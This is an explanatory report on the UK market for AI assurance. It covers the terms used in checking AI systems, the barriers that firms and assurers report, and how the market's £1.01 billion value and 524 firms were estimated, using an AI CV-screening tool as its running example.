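# AI assurance markets: what holds back and what drives internal and third-party checks on AI systems

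## What AI assurance is and how its market is organised

AI assurance is the work of checking whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust, and telling others the result. The idea comes from accountancy, where an auditor examines a company's books so that investors do not have to rely on the directors' word. Cyber security and quality management adopted it later. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the findings in a form that others can use. Organisations do some of this work themselves and buy some of it from outside firms. British policymakers have tried to develop the market for outside assurance since December 2021, when the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government unit, published *The roadmap to an effective AI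 assurance ecosystem* (2021).

*Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a UK government guide for employers, includes an example in which an employer wants a tool to score job applicants from their CVs and cover letters. The employer asks the supplier for evidence of a bias audit. The auditor has compared the tool's performance by sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and the results suggest that the tool may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. After the supplier discloses this, the employer buys the tool but sends applicants who declare a disability to human reviewers, and the supplier commits to a new audit every six months. Nobody declares the tool fair, but the employer changes its hiring process because of one specific finding.

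CDEI distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. An employer can harm applicants by trusting a biased tool, or miss the benefits of a sound one by distrusting it. Assurance should match trust to trustworthiness, which CDEI calls justified trust. This requires both reliable evidence and a way to communicate it. A supplier may know that its tool works but have no way to show this to a recruitment manager who cannot read a technical evaluation.

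### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people in the field use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Bogen argues that this confusion leads people to expect different things from the same exercise. Her example is red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to make it misbehave. A firm might ask for red teaming to discover unforeseen harms, which requires a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their methods, or to check whether a particular safeguard holds, which a few specialists following a fixed protocol may do better.

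The table applies the main terms to the CV tool.

| Term | What it involves | With the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measuring how a system behaves, often against a set benchmark | The supplier measures how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters |
| Impact assessment | Anticipating effects on people, usually before use | The employer asks likely applicants what could go wrong |
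| Audit | Checking against stated criteria and reporting a finding | An auditor compares scores across groups of applicants |
| Certification | An independent body's written statement that something meets a standard | A certifier confirms that the supplier manages its AI work as a standard requires |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body's confirmation that a certifier or tester is competent and impartial | The accreditation body examines the certifier and never looks at the tool |

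Conformity assessment is the general term for showing that something meets specified requirements. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation as forms of conformity assessment in *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*. Assurance is broader because it also includes methods such as impact assessment, which has no pass mark. Formal verification, at the opposite extreme, is a mathematical proof that software satisfies a stated property. It suits properties that people can define exactly, and CDEI points out that nobody can prove in this way that a system's outputs are fair.

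An evaluation on its own can mislead a buyer. CDEI notes that performance testing shows whether a system meets its requirements but cannot show that the requirements were wrong. If the supplier trained the CV tool to reproduce an employer's past hiring decisions, the tool could score very well on a test of how closely it matches those decisions and still repeat any prejudice in them.

The UK government also says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." An auditor who chooses the criteria as well as applying them is giving a professional opinion. That opinion may be good, but a second auditor could choose different criteria and reach a different result. For this reason, CDEI thought in 2021 that existing AI audits were closer to advisory work. In September 2025 the government still described the relevant standards as under development, so under the strict definition a fair amount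 of what firms sell as assurance is probably advice.

### Who checks whom

Accountants describe an assurance engagement as a relationship between three parties, and CDEI applies this model to AI. The responsible party, here the supplier of the CV tool, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner, or assurer, examines it. The assurance user, here the employer, relies on the assurer's conclusion.

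The scheme's four other elements are a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The question "Is this tool ethical?" is unsuitable for assurance because no two assurers would measure ethics the same way. An assurer can answer "Does the tool pass men and women with equivalent qualifications at similar rates?" if the parties agree beforehand what "equivalent" and "similar" mean and the assurer sees enough applications to compare the rates.

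Once the employer starts sifting real candidates, it becomes responsible for the tool and answerable to its board, regulators and the people it turns down. The supplier may have built the tool on another developer's model and may rely on that developer's tests. *User needs for AI assurance* (CDEI, 2021) warned that these users of assurance have different needs and that their interests can conflict. Developers want clear rules so that they know where their liability ends. Rejected applicants, who have the most at stake but are usually not party to the contract, need to understand enough about the decision to exercise their legal rights.

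A second set of terms describes the checker's relation to the thing checked. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls a check first-party if the manufacturer or supplier does it, second-party if the user or purchaser does it, and third-party if an independent body does it. The supplier's own bias test is therefore first-party, while a test the employer runs on last year's applications before signing is second-party. The UK government says a third-party assurer must be independent of the product and have no "user interest" in it.

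These labels don't indicate how good a check is. ISO tells standards writers to stay neutral, so that a supplier, a purchaser or an independent body can apply the same text. CDEI argues for third-party checks because outsiders often cannot tell whether findings from suppliers and buyers, who have business interests in the outcome, describe the system accurately.

Bogen grades independence more finely, by who decides which systems the assessor sees, what the assessor may ask and whether the findings are published. An auditor hired and briefed by the supplier can be a third party and still reach only the middle of her scale. For the top grade, the assessor must be free to choose the questions and describe the findings without the supplier having a say. Academics and journalists more often have this freedom.

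### Why such a market should exist

The standard economic argument comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, which describes a used-car market where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. The same argument applies to the CV tool, here with invented prices. A good tool is worth £100,000 to an employer and costs £80,000 to supply, while a poor one is worth £40,000 and costs £20,000. Half the tools on sale are good, and employers cannot tell which half.

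Given those odds, an employer will pay at most the average value, £70,000. The supplier of a good tool would lose £10,000 on each sale at that price, so it leaves the market, and sales that would have benefited both sides do not happen. Once employers realise that only poor tools remain, they will pay at most £40,000.

Suppose an assurer charges £5,000 for a test that poor tools fail. The good supplier pays the fee, shows employers the result, and can charge up to £100,000, for a profit of up to £15,000. At these prices, the supplier could make a profit with any fee below £20,000. The scheme stops working if poor tools can also pass.

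Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* makes the same case for the present AI market. Resaro sells AI testing and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the kind of purchase it describes is familiar. When a buyer asks how accurate a system is, the vendor typically gives a benchmark score from controlled conditions, possibly for the underlying model rather than the whole product. Resaro argues that a car dealer who refused to give a stopping distance would lose the customer, but that AI vendors can withhold comparable information without consequence.

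That last observation doesn't fit Akerlof's argument well. His buyers know they can't judge quality, so they offer less for everything, which gives a good seller a reason to pay for proof. Resaro also reports that many organisations do not realise how little they can see. Such buyers will pay a good tool's price for any tool with a convincing demonstration, so an audit earns the good supplier nothing. The lemons argument therefore shows that assurance could create value, but not that buyers will ask for it. In *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, Partnership on AI (a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups) describes demand for independent assurance as low. The lemons argument also leaves out the applicants. An employer may be content with a tool that is quick and cheap but unfair to people it never meets.

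### From the standard to the accreditation body

An employer who cannot judge a CV tool probably cannot judge an audit of it either, so the lemons problem applies to audits too. Older industries deal with this through a chain of institutions, each vouching for something different.

Standards bodies come first. ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish documents on which experts have reached a consensus. They vouch that a definition, method or management process is sound, but not that anyone complies with it. The type of standard matters a good deal for the CV tool. An auditor can use a measurement standard to calculate a gap between groups of applicants, but only a performance standard would set how large a gap is acceptable. In 2021, CDEI doubted that people would ever agree on such thresholds for every use, and advised starting with measurement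 and management processes.

The assurer then vouches for a finding about how a particular tool behaved, based on specific evidence and criteria. An assurer who also issues certificates is a certifier. A certificate is a narrower and more formal claim that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. ISO does not issue certificates itself, and its *Conformity assessment* directs anyone who wants one to an outside certification body.

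For AI, the certificate is often for ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, so the certifier is vouching for how the supplier organises its AI work. A supplier could hold this certificate legitimately and still sell a CV tool that ranks disabled applicants too low. The certificate makes it more likely that someone at the supplier is responsible for noticing such problems, but it is not a test result for the tool.

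The accreditation body is at the top of the hierarchy. In the UK, the government appoints the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to this role. CDEI says UKAS's job is to "check the checkers", which means vouching that a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent, impartial and consistent. Government policy is that anyone seeking third-party conformity assessment should use a UKAS-accredited body.

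There is still little accreditation for AI assurance. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and existing efforts were limited in scope. UKAS also cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service" to clients whose own services it may have to review, because of the conflict of interest. An employer may therefore find that an accredited body certified its supplier's management, while the bias audit is backed only by the auditor's reputation, even though the audit bears much more directly on the employer's applicants.

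### Who sells assurance

In 2025, the UK government put the number of companies in the British AI assurance market at more than 524. They are of several types. Among specialist firms, Holistic AI sells a platform for bias audits, risk assessment and monitoring, and BABL AI audits automated hiring tools. Developers assure their own systems and also offer free tools to others, such as IBM's Fairness 360 toolkit and Microsoft's impact assessment template.

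Accountancy and consulting firms bring auditing experience and existing clients. The accountancy profession is keen to do this work. ACCA, an international body for accountants, argues in *AI assessments* that careful, independent assessments can build confidence in AI across whole economies. Some accountants would be selling these assessments. Certification bodies are also moving into technical testing. BSI, which has a role in national standards, offers a service that examines algorithms, models and datasets.

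Non-profit organisations and university researchers also supply assurance or the materials for it. ForHumanity, a US-led non-profit, writes audit rules that an auditor can answer only with "compliant" or "non-compliant", which leaves less room to favour a client. Government bodies have narrower remits. The UK's AI Security Institute studies security risks from the most advanced AI, so it would not help an employer with doubts about a CV tool. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can audit how organisations use AI on personal data.

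### The 2021 roadmap and the 2026 map

In its roadmap, CDEI foresaw a "thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years", or by December 2026. The model was the British cyber security industry, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time staff and added almost £4 billion to the UK economy. CDEI expected private assurers to do most of the routine checking, so that regulators could spend their limited resources on risky, contentious or novel cases.

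It named six areas for work: demand, the supply of assurance services, standards, a profession for assurers, regulation and independent research. It found that demand at the time was limited and focused on risks to companies' reputations, that the market was fragmented and mostly served developers, and that nobody knew which model of professional training and accreditation would suit assurers.

Much of that diagnosis still held as the deadline approached. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and efforts "largely ad hoc". Two months later the UK government called the market nascent and the quality of its services unclear, and promised a consortium to lay the foundations of a profession. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes how the consortium had divided the work by 2026: BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads on professionalisation,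 the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement, and techUK, a trade association, connects assurers with buyers. These tasks are sensible, but they are early steps in the plan.

Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, written by John Howell and published in February 2026, gives a fuller account. Its core components are close to CDEI's: criteria to assess against, methods for assessing, and people competent to do it. Howell puts more weight on the flow of information between them, and argues that governments and affected communities need grounds for trust as much as buyers do. His 12 recommendations to policymakers include recognising internal as well as external assurance, giving outside assurers the access they need, and creating ways to establish trust in the assurers themselves. He also wants policy to reflect that assurance matters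 most at the level of the whole system and must continue after launch. The employer would therefore test the CV tool as its recruiters actually use it, and test it again later, because a good result for the language model inside it wouldn't show how well the whole tool works in use or whether it still works well months later.

Resaro's *Mapping the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, a companion to Howell's report, divides what an assurer can examine into the organisation's management system, the AI system and its technical components, and the system's impact. For the CV tool, these are three separate jobs: reviewing how the supplier assigns responsibility for its models, testing the scores, and finding out whom recruiters interview after seeing the scores.

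## What firms say holds assurance back

Suppliers of good AI tools are not rushing to pay for proof of their quality, although the lemons argument alone suggests they would. Since 2022, British officials and regulators have asked firms, assurers and members of the public why. The most common answers are ignorance, missing standards and unclear rules, but they vary a good deal depending on who is answering. None of the studies repeats an earlier one's questions, so trends are hard to establish.

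### Recruitment, finance and automated vehicles in 2022

For CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), the technology minister hosted two roundtables, one with AI developers and one with assurers. CDEI also ran a symposium with techUK, interviewed people at companies ranging from start-ups to multinationals, and surveyed 41 people online.

CDEI sorted what it heard into four types of barrier:

- **Workforce:** staff who build AI often don't know what risks are specific to it, or can't fix the ones they find. Staff who buy it often don't know that they may have to monitor it.
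- **Organisational:** senior managers who have never heard of responsible AI don't fund it, and small firms lack the money and time to adopt standards.
- **Operational and market:** assurers use different metrics and methods, so buyers struggle to choose between them.
- **Governance:** firms hesitate to pay for assurance that future regulation could make irrelevant.

The governance barrier can reinforce itself. It makes sense for any one firm to wait for the rules, but if most firms wait, assurers have few clients to learn from and regulators have little established practice to base rules on.

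CDEI also asked survey respondents to pick the three most pressing barriers in their sector and turned the answers into priority ratings. The table shows the ratings most useful for comparing the sectors.

| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Not knowing which techniques exist | Medium | High | Low |
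| No signposted best practice | Not identified | High | High |
| Relevant standards not available | Not identified | High | High |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Not identified | High | Low |
| No way to get recognition for assurance | Not identified | Low | High |
| Cost of standards | Not identified | Low | Low |

Recruitment firms mostly buy their AI tools and have little expertise of their own. CDEI found that they may assume the supplier has already done the necessary checks. An employer who believes this about a CV tool has no reason to ask for a bias audit, which helps explain why lack of demand ranks so high.

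Finance firms were used to audits and risk controls, and had an experienced regulator in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They found it hard to work out how to adapt those controls to AI. Some doubted that they needed new standards, and CDEI concluded that clearer pointers to good practice might help them more.

Vehicle makers already knew about safety testing, so few complained that they couldn't find assurance techniques. They wanted a certificate or quality mark to show customers what they had done.

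The vehicle respondents also said that relevant standards were not available, although one public database at the time listed more than 175 published standards on connected and automated driving. CDEI attributes their answer to low awareness, but some respondents may have known of those standards and found them unsuitable. In either case, a firm's report that something is unavailable is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

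CDEI's text lists regulatory uncertainty among the key barriers in recruitment, which has no dedicated regulator, yet it doesn't appear in that sector's survey results. Finance firms, which do have a dedicated regulator, rated it high. Perhaps firms worry most about unclear rules when they expect someone to enforce them.

The finer differences are weak evidence. If the 41 respondents were spread evenly, each sector had about 14 people, who each chose three of 13 barriers. With only 42 choices per sector, two or three people could move a barrier from low to high. CDEI warns that the gaps in the recruitment column may reflect an even smaller group. Because respondents had to choose exactly three barriers, the results also leave out any others they faced. CDEI describes lack of money as a common barrier in its general findings, especially for small firms, but the cost of standards comes near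 the bottom in every sector, possibly because it was many people's fourth choice.

The study probably understates indifference to AI assurance, because people who attend a government event on the subject or fill in a survey about it have at least heard of it.

### Firms that aren't sure they can show compliance

The next round of research was much larger. By then CDEI had become a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) combines an economic study of the market with a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 30 interviews with senior people in recruitment, finance and automated vehicles, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) describes the survey and interviews more fully.

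Among leaders whose organisations already used AI, 86% expected to keep using it, but only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their systems complied with UK regulations. The reasons they gave were limited understanding of the UK's regulatory approach (52%), of assurance techniques (50%) and of AI assurance in general (48%). People in medicine and manufacturing were more comfortable than those in media, marketing and public relations, who were the least comfortable. Houghton and King suggest that medicine benefits from heavy regulation and more mature AI tools.

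The 44% measures confidence, and a recruitment manager who has never read the data protection rules may still feel confident about them. Evidence of what firms do is scarcer. *AI Assurance* (2025) describes audits of developers and providers of AI recruitment tools by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It was published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the ICO works with the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. The ICO found considerable room for improvement in data protection and in managing AI risks, even though the suppliers had volunteered to be audited and so were presumably not the worst in the market.

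DSIT also asked leaders which assurance techniques they were familiar with:

- Risk assessment: 98%
- Performance testing: 94%
- Compliance audit: 94%
- Bias audit: 62%
- Conformity assessment: 61%
- Model cards (short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits): 37%
- Red teaming: 35%

Businesses used the most familiar techniques long before they had any AI. Nearly every manager has come across a risk assessment, if only for fire safety, so the 98% doesn't show that firms assess the risks of their AI. The 62% is more useful for the CV tool, because it means that more than a third of business leaders were unfamiliar with the technique most likely to reveal that the tool ranks disabled applicants too low.

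Few respondents preferred the government's term, "AI assurance", either. Asked what they would call making sure that AI works and that people use it as intended, 30% chose "AI governance" and 10% chose "AI assurance". One banker told Houghton and King that "AI assurance" was "too woolly" and that managing AI risk was one small part of the bank's existing risk management. Only 6% of respondents saw no barriers to understanding the terminology. The most common complaint, from 31%, was that it had no international standard.

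It is unclear how much this holds assurance back. A bank that dislikes the term can still test its credit models thoroughly and call the work risk management. Measuring demand by asking about "AI assurance" will miss that work. The confusion does more harm when a firm buys an audit, since it may not get the kind it expected.

Another reason vocabulary is prominent in these findings is that DSIT's unit asked for a study of terminology, and business leaders who are asked about terms will report problems with them. The study was also meant to find out whether firms would value a tool to translate the terminology, and DSIT then announced that it was building one. With 1,347 respondents, sampling error is a much smaller worry than in 2022. The harder problem is that recognising a technique, or feeling comfortable, does not mean a firm will decide to pay for a check.

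### What members of the public want, and what they do

Firms might buy more assurance if their customers insisted on it. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes the focus groups behind DSIT's findings on this. Each of the 35 participants joined two 90-minute online discussions a week apart. The second covered face recognition for unlocking a phone, AI-designed lesson plans, personalised healthcare and driverless cars.

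Participants did not trust checks that only the developer had made, because developers profit from a favourable result. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. The term "performance testing" only partly reassured them, since they assumed that companies test products for their own benefit. "Validation" reassured them more, possibly because the researchers' explanation of it mentioned an independent check.

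In practice, though, the same participants said that they normally judge a product by its brand, a friend's recommendation or a certification mark, and seldom ask whether anyone has tested it. Thinks Insight & Strategy note that participants asked for more detail only after long discussion, and already used products such as Alexa without it. For driverless cars, even knowing about safety tests was not enough, and many wanted to see other people use the cars first.

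Participants hardly worried about bias, and most struggled to see how software could treat people unfairly in something like a job application. DSIT concludes that consumers' purchases give firms no clear signal about which risks matter. The signal is even weaker for a CV-screening tool, because applicants don't choose it and may never learn which one was used.

A study of thirty-five people can show what sort of reasons the public has, but not how common they are, so DSIT somewhat overstates the evidence when it refers to what "the public" thinks. Still, it is easy to believe that people distrust developers and buy their products anyway, which means that public distrust alone puts little pressure on firms.

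### What assurers find difficult

*Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (DRCF, 2024) reports regulators' interviews with an unstated number of companies that sell AI assurance. These companies wanted universally accepted technical standards and an agreed definition of AI assurance. They told the regulators that standards encourage box-ticking unless enforceable rules back them, and that regulators need standards as a baseline for enforcing laws. They also wanted regulators to make clear that firms should take assurance seriously.

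That last request may be right, but it would benefit people who sell assurance, so regulators need other evidence for it. The interviewees' admissions about themselves are more persuasive, since they had no commercial reason to invent them. They struggled to find staff who understood machine learning, cyber security and the client's field. Smaller firms might have too few people to provide a good tailored service, and larger ones might lack specialists in areas such as facial recognition or automated hiring. Assurers also said they needed to do more work before they could offer checks against some UK regimes, including the one for online safety.

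Assurers also had trouble getting access to the systems. The client has often bought the system from another company and can't open it up for inspection. In other cases, the client doesn't know that the model carries risks, or doesn't want a review to delay a launch.

In 2025 the four regulators responded to some of the calls for clarity by setting out where assurance could fit within their rules. Ofcom recommends that online services consider external assessments when they assess the risk of illegal content. The ICO looks for evidence of external audit when it inspects an organisation, and has asked firms under investigation to commission one. According to DRCF, the FCA's position is that financial firms may use assurance to support compliance but remain responsible for complying. Firms now have better guidance than in 2022 on whether assurance would help them, though in most of these cases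 they are still not required to buy it.

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap lists four barriers for third-party assurers: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. On quality, it says that people can earn certificates in AI assurance skills, but that no UKAS-accredited body issues them. It also cites a claim by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, that up to 38% of AI governance tools "may utilise metrics that could result in harm". A year earlier, DSIT had reported the same finding differently, saying that 38% of tools "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics. A guide can mention a flawed metric without using it in a test, so the figure is weaker evidence of bad assurance than the roadmap's wording suggests.

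The evidence on skills is stronger. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurers train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. There is also no clear route into the job.

Access to information is one barrier, because clients fear exposing trade secrets and may not have kept the records an assurer needs. Limited innovation is another, because AI is changing faster than the methods for checking it. Assurers have few places to develop new methods with developers, and investors have little incentive to fund the work.

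All four problems are on the sellers' side, whereas the 2022 list was mostly about buyers who didn't know about assurance, couldn't choose it or wouldn't fund it. No one has shown that demand recovered in between. The roadmap was about third-party assurers and drew on roundtables with industry, regulators, standards and accreditation bodies, and assurers. If the government fixed all four problems, Britain could still have competent assurers with good access but few clients.

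### Defence and security

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) covers both sides of the market in defence, national security and policing. It draws on public documents and 15 interviews with government and industry, held between August and October 2025. The Alan Turing Institute carried out the study with support from Imperial College London. Several interviewees described what their organisations had built or bought, which is closer to observed behaviour than anything in the larger surveys.

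The intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there was hardly any outside market for assurance. They built their own assurance processes and still use outside tools only for specialised tests. One interviewee said the armed forces have "pockets of excellence", but others described their AI assurance as immature. Police forces have less experience, though they have used independent outside testers for live facial recognition.

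Secrecy makes some of the usual barriers worse. A buyer may be unable to tell the open market what it needs, or to show the data to anyone without security clearance. As a result, police buyers tend to return to the same few vetted companies. Procurement is also slow, and one interviewee said that if defence bought AI models the way it buys tanks, it would get one model a decade.

Assurers have their own reasons to avoid defence work. Short contracts give them little reason to develop a service that may end with the pilot, and a start-up may not be able to afford a project if it would lose the rights to its own tool. Interviewees also thought too many assurers concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, when defence needs checks on a much wider range of systems.

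Karner and colleagues found that some people in the sector assume every system they buy has already been through assurance. CDEI heard much the same about recruitment three years earlier. Others see assurance as a box-ticking exercise. One interviewee said that colleagues regard it as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and value it less than getting on with delivery.

Karner and colleagues list six challenges for supply and eight for demand, but several of them seem to reinforce one another. Government buyers can't tell which assurers are good, so they often adapt their own processes instead. Outside assurers then miss the work that would teach them what defence needs, and their services remain a poor fit. Secrecy probably makes this cycle stronger in defence than elsewhere, but an employer who can't judge a bias audit could also fall back on internal checks. The 15 interviews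 can't show how common the cycle is.

### Which barriers have lasted

The table shows who faces each barrier and what seems to have happened to it since 2022. "Persisted" means that different people made much the same complaint in later studies. The evidence for the regulator column is weaker than for the others, since most of it is what assurers and researchers say about regulators.

| Barrier | Buyer | Assurer | Regulator | 2022 to 2026 |
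|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Doesn't know what evidence to ask for | Can't find staff with the right mix of knowledge | Has few dedicated resources in sectors such as recruitment | Persisted |
| Weak demand | Sees little benefit, or assumes the supplier has checked | Has too few dependable clients | | Persisted |
| Unsettled standards and quality | Can't compare assurers | Can't prove that its service is good | Has no agreed baseline to enforce | Persisted |
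| Confusing terms | Can't tell what a service includes | Struggles to explain what it sells | | Persisted |
| Lack of guidance | Can't find suitable techniques or standards | | | Eased |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Fears paying for the wrong thing | Isn't ready to check against some UK rules | Has to explain how optional checks fit its rules | Partly eased |
| Access to systems | Fears leaks, or doesn't control the supplier's system | Can't see enough to test properly | | New in the 2024 studies |
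| Pace of AI development | Puts deadlines before checks | Has methods that fall behind | | Prominent from 2025 |

A lack of skills is the barrier that seems most clearly to have persisted. All three sectors rated skills a high priority in 2022, and they come up in every later study of firms or assurers. CDEI wrote about staff at firms that build and buy AI, but later research is as much about the assurers' own staff. A year after the government's roadmap, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still described a field with no agreed competency framework, unclear career paths and no professional body. The consortium promised in the roadmap had started work on a skills framework, a code of ethics and a map of the information assurers need.

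Lack of guidance is the barrier that has most clearly eased. Firms asked CDEI for libraries of techniques and practical advice, and by the end of 2024 the government had published its introduction to AI assurance, its recruitment guide and a collection of assurance techniques. It had also helped to fund the AI Standards Hub, an online library of standards. It is less certain that firms feel better informed, since limited understanding of techniques was still one of the main reasons for discomfort in the 2024 survey.

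Some sectors may now have more frameworks than they can use. techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), which draws on industry sessions in five sectors, recommends building on established practices rather than creating new ones. It found that finance was comparatively advanced because it has long checked financial models, while schools lacked the capacity to evaluate vendors' claims. Finance and recruitment differed in a similar way in 2022.

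It is harder to tell when access to systems became a barrier. CDEI didn't list it among the barriers in 2022, even though it had held a roundtable with assurers. Assurers may have met the problem only once they did more technical work, or CDEI may not have asked about it. The pace of AI development is more likely to be a new barrier. The government's response included an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round due in spring 2026. That September, techUK was still planning a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". techUK also reported growing demand for assurance from investors, insurers and procurement teams. That would be a change from 2022, but techUK gave no figures, and it is a trade association whose members would benefit.

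A US survey from the same month suggests a barrier that the British research has mostly treated as a side issue. EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that companies are deploying autonomous AI faster than they are putting controls on it. EY is an accountancy and consulting firm that sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) covers 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 98% of which had a formal AI governance policy. Among the 91% piloting or deploying AI agents, 47% admitted that someone had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline.

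EY chose the questions, but executives gain nothing by admitting this, so they are unlikely to have inflated the 47%. These companies are also much richer than most firms in the British studies, and nearly all had a policy. More guidance would probably not have helped the ones that skipped it, because they were short of time.

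## How large the market is and how that is estimated

Despite these barriers, many British companies already sell AI assurance or do it in-house. The UK government values this work at £1.01 billion a year in gross value added (GVA), the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up producing it. The figure comes from a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for DSIT.

### From a list of firms to £1.01 billion

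Frontier won the work in a small competition. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists the contract at £159,725, running from late November 2023 to March 2024. DSIT published the result in November 2024 as an annex to its report on the market.

DSIT's report gives Frontier's results without explaining how Frontier found the firms or calculated GVA from their turnover. The best clue to the search method is a study of a neighbouring market, data assurance, which covers checks on data and on how organisations handle it. Frontier Economics (2021) worked on that study with glass.ai. The Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market* describes how their software read the websites of more than two million UK businesses, along with news, social media and the official company register, Companies House. The UK government later cited the study's count of 890 firms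 with 30,000 staff as a sign of what AI assurance could become. Frontier may have searched for AI assurance firms in much the same way, but DSIT doesn't confirm this.

A search of websites finds firms that call themselves assurers, some of which may not do assurance work. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of the field in which only 37% of self-identified practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

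DSIT counts two groups of products as AI assurance: consulting, advice, training and tools that help a firm plan its assurance and set up processes, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. Accreditation might become a third group, but in 2024 Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. The first group is so broad that a training course on AI risk counts towards the £1.01 billion even if nobody tests a system as a result.

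Once analysts have a list of firms, they have to decide how much of each firm's business is assurance. Suppose a consultancy has a turnover of £10 million, of which 5%, or £500,000, comes from AI assurance. It spends £200,000 of that on software, office rent and subcontractors, so its assurance work contributes £300,000 in gross value added. If the analyst had put the share at 10% and doubled the costs to match, the estimate would have been £600,000. The share is easy to judge for a company that sells only bias audits, and much harder for a developer whose engineers test models between other tasks. A developer that checks only its own models has no assurance sales, so an analyst would have to value the work by its cost, which is mostly wages.

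Converting turnover to GVA can also introduce error. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that revenue at dedicated AI companies rose from £4.4 billion to £4.9 billion in a year, while their GVA rose from £1.2 billion to £2.2 billion. GVA was therefore about 27% of revenue in 2023 and 45% in 2024. At those ratios, £1.01 billion of GVA would imply turnover of between £2.2 billion and £3.7 billion. Assurance firms may have different costs, but treating the £1.01 billion as sales would probably understate them by half or more.

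### Who the 524 firms are

DSIT divides the suppliers into four types. It gives a separate GVA figure only for the specialists.

| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms | GVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% | Not given |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% | Not given |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% | £0.36 billion |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% | Not given |
| **Total** | **524** | **100%** | **£1.01 billion** |

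The 524 suppliers together employ an estimated 12,572 people on assurance. DSIT gives no margin of error for either figure, though it does give a range, 47% to 69%, for the share of suppliers in London.

Developers are the largest group, so the headline figure overstates the market for independent checks. The staffing figures allow a rough estimate of the developers' share. DSIT says that specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people in the diversified firms and in-house adopters. The average worker in the market produces about £80,000 of GVA, so if those 500 people are average, they produce about £40 million. Subtracting that and the specialists' GVA from the total would leave £0.61 billion, or 60%, for the developers.

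Third-party assurance would then be worth about £0.4 billion at most. The figure could be higher because some developers may sell checks to other companies, or lower because the specialists also sell training and advice. The estimate fits the UK government's description of third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market.

Five hundred people spread over 215 diversified firms is an average of between two and three each. DSIT doesn't define "diversified firms", but the label suggests companies that sell assurance alongside other services, as the big accountancy and consulting firms do. Two or three people would be very few for a firm like that, so either most of these firms do very little assurance or Frontier's method missed some of their staff.

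The specialists also differ in size. Their average GVA is £4.3 million, about what 53 average workers produce, yet DSIT describes them as mostly microbusinesses (firms with fewer than ten staff) and other small and medium-sized companies. A few larger specialists must therefore account for much of the £0.36 billion total.

A count of 33 is far too low to include every British organisation that checks the AI it uses. Banks that call these checks risk management may be missing from the total. DSIT also leaves out charities, universities and research institutes, because they don't provide commercial services. The £1.01 billion therefore includes a lot of internal assurance by developers, and probably very little by the companies that buy AI from them.

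### The count of 161 and other comparisons

The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two counts of companies. The foreword refers to "over 524 companies operating in the market", which repeats the 2024 estimate and doesn't come from a new survey. The introduction says that DSIT's 2024 analysis identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The government doesn't define the 161, and no combination of the four types of supplier adds up to it.

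The most likely explanation is that 161 firms have their headquarters in Britain and the rest are foreign companies that operate there. DSIT calls its 84 specialists UK-based, so the other 77 of the 161 would belong to the remaining three types. If so, more than two thirds of the firms in Britain's AI assurance market are foreign, which matters for a policy meant to build a British industry. But this is a guess from the wording, so the 161 shouldn't replace the 524 or appear next to the £1.01 billion as if both figures covered the same firms.

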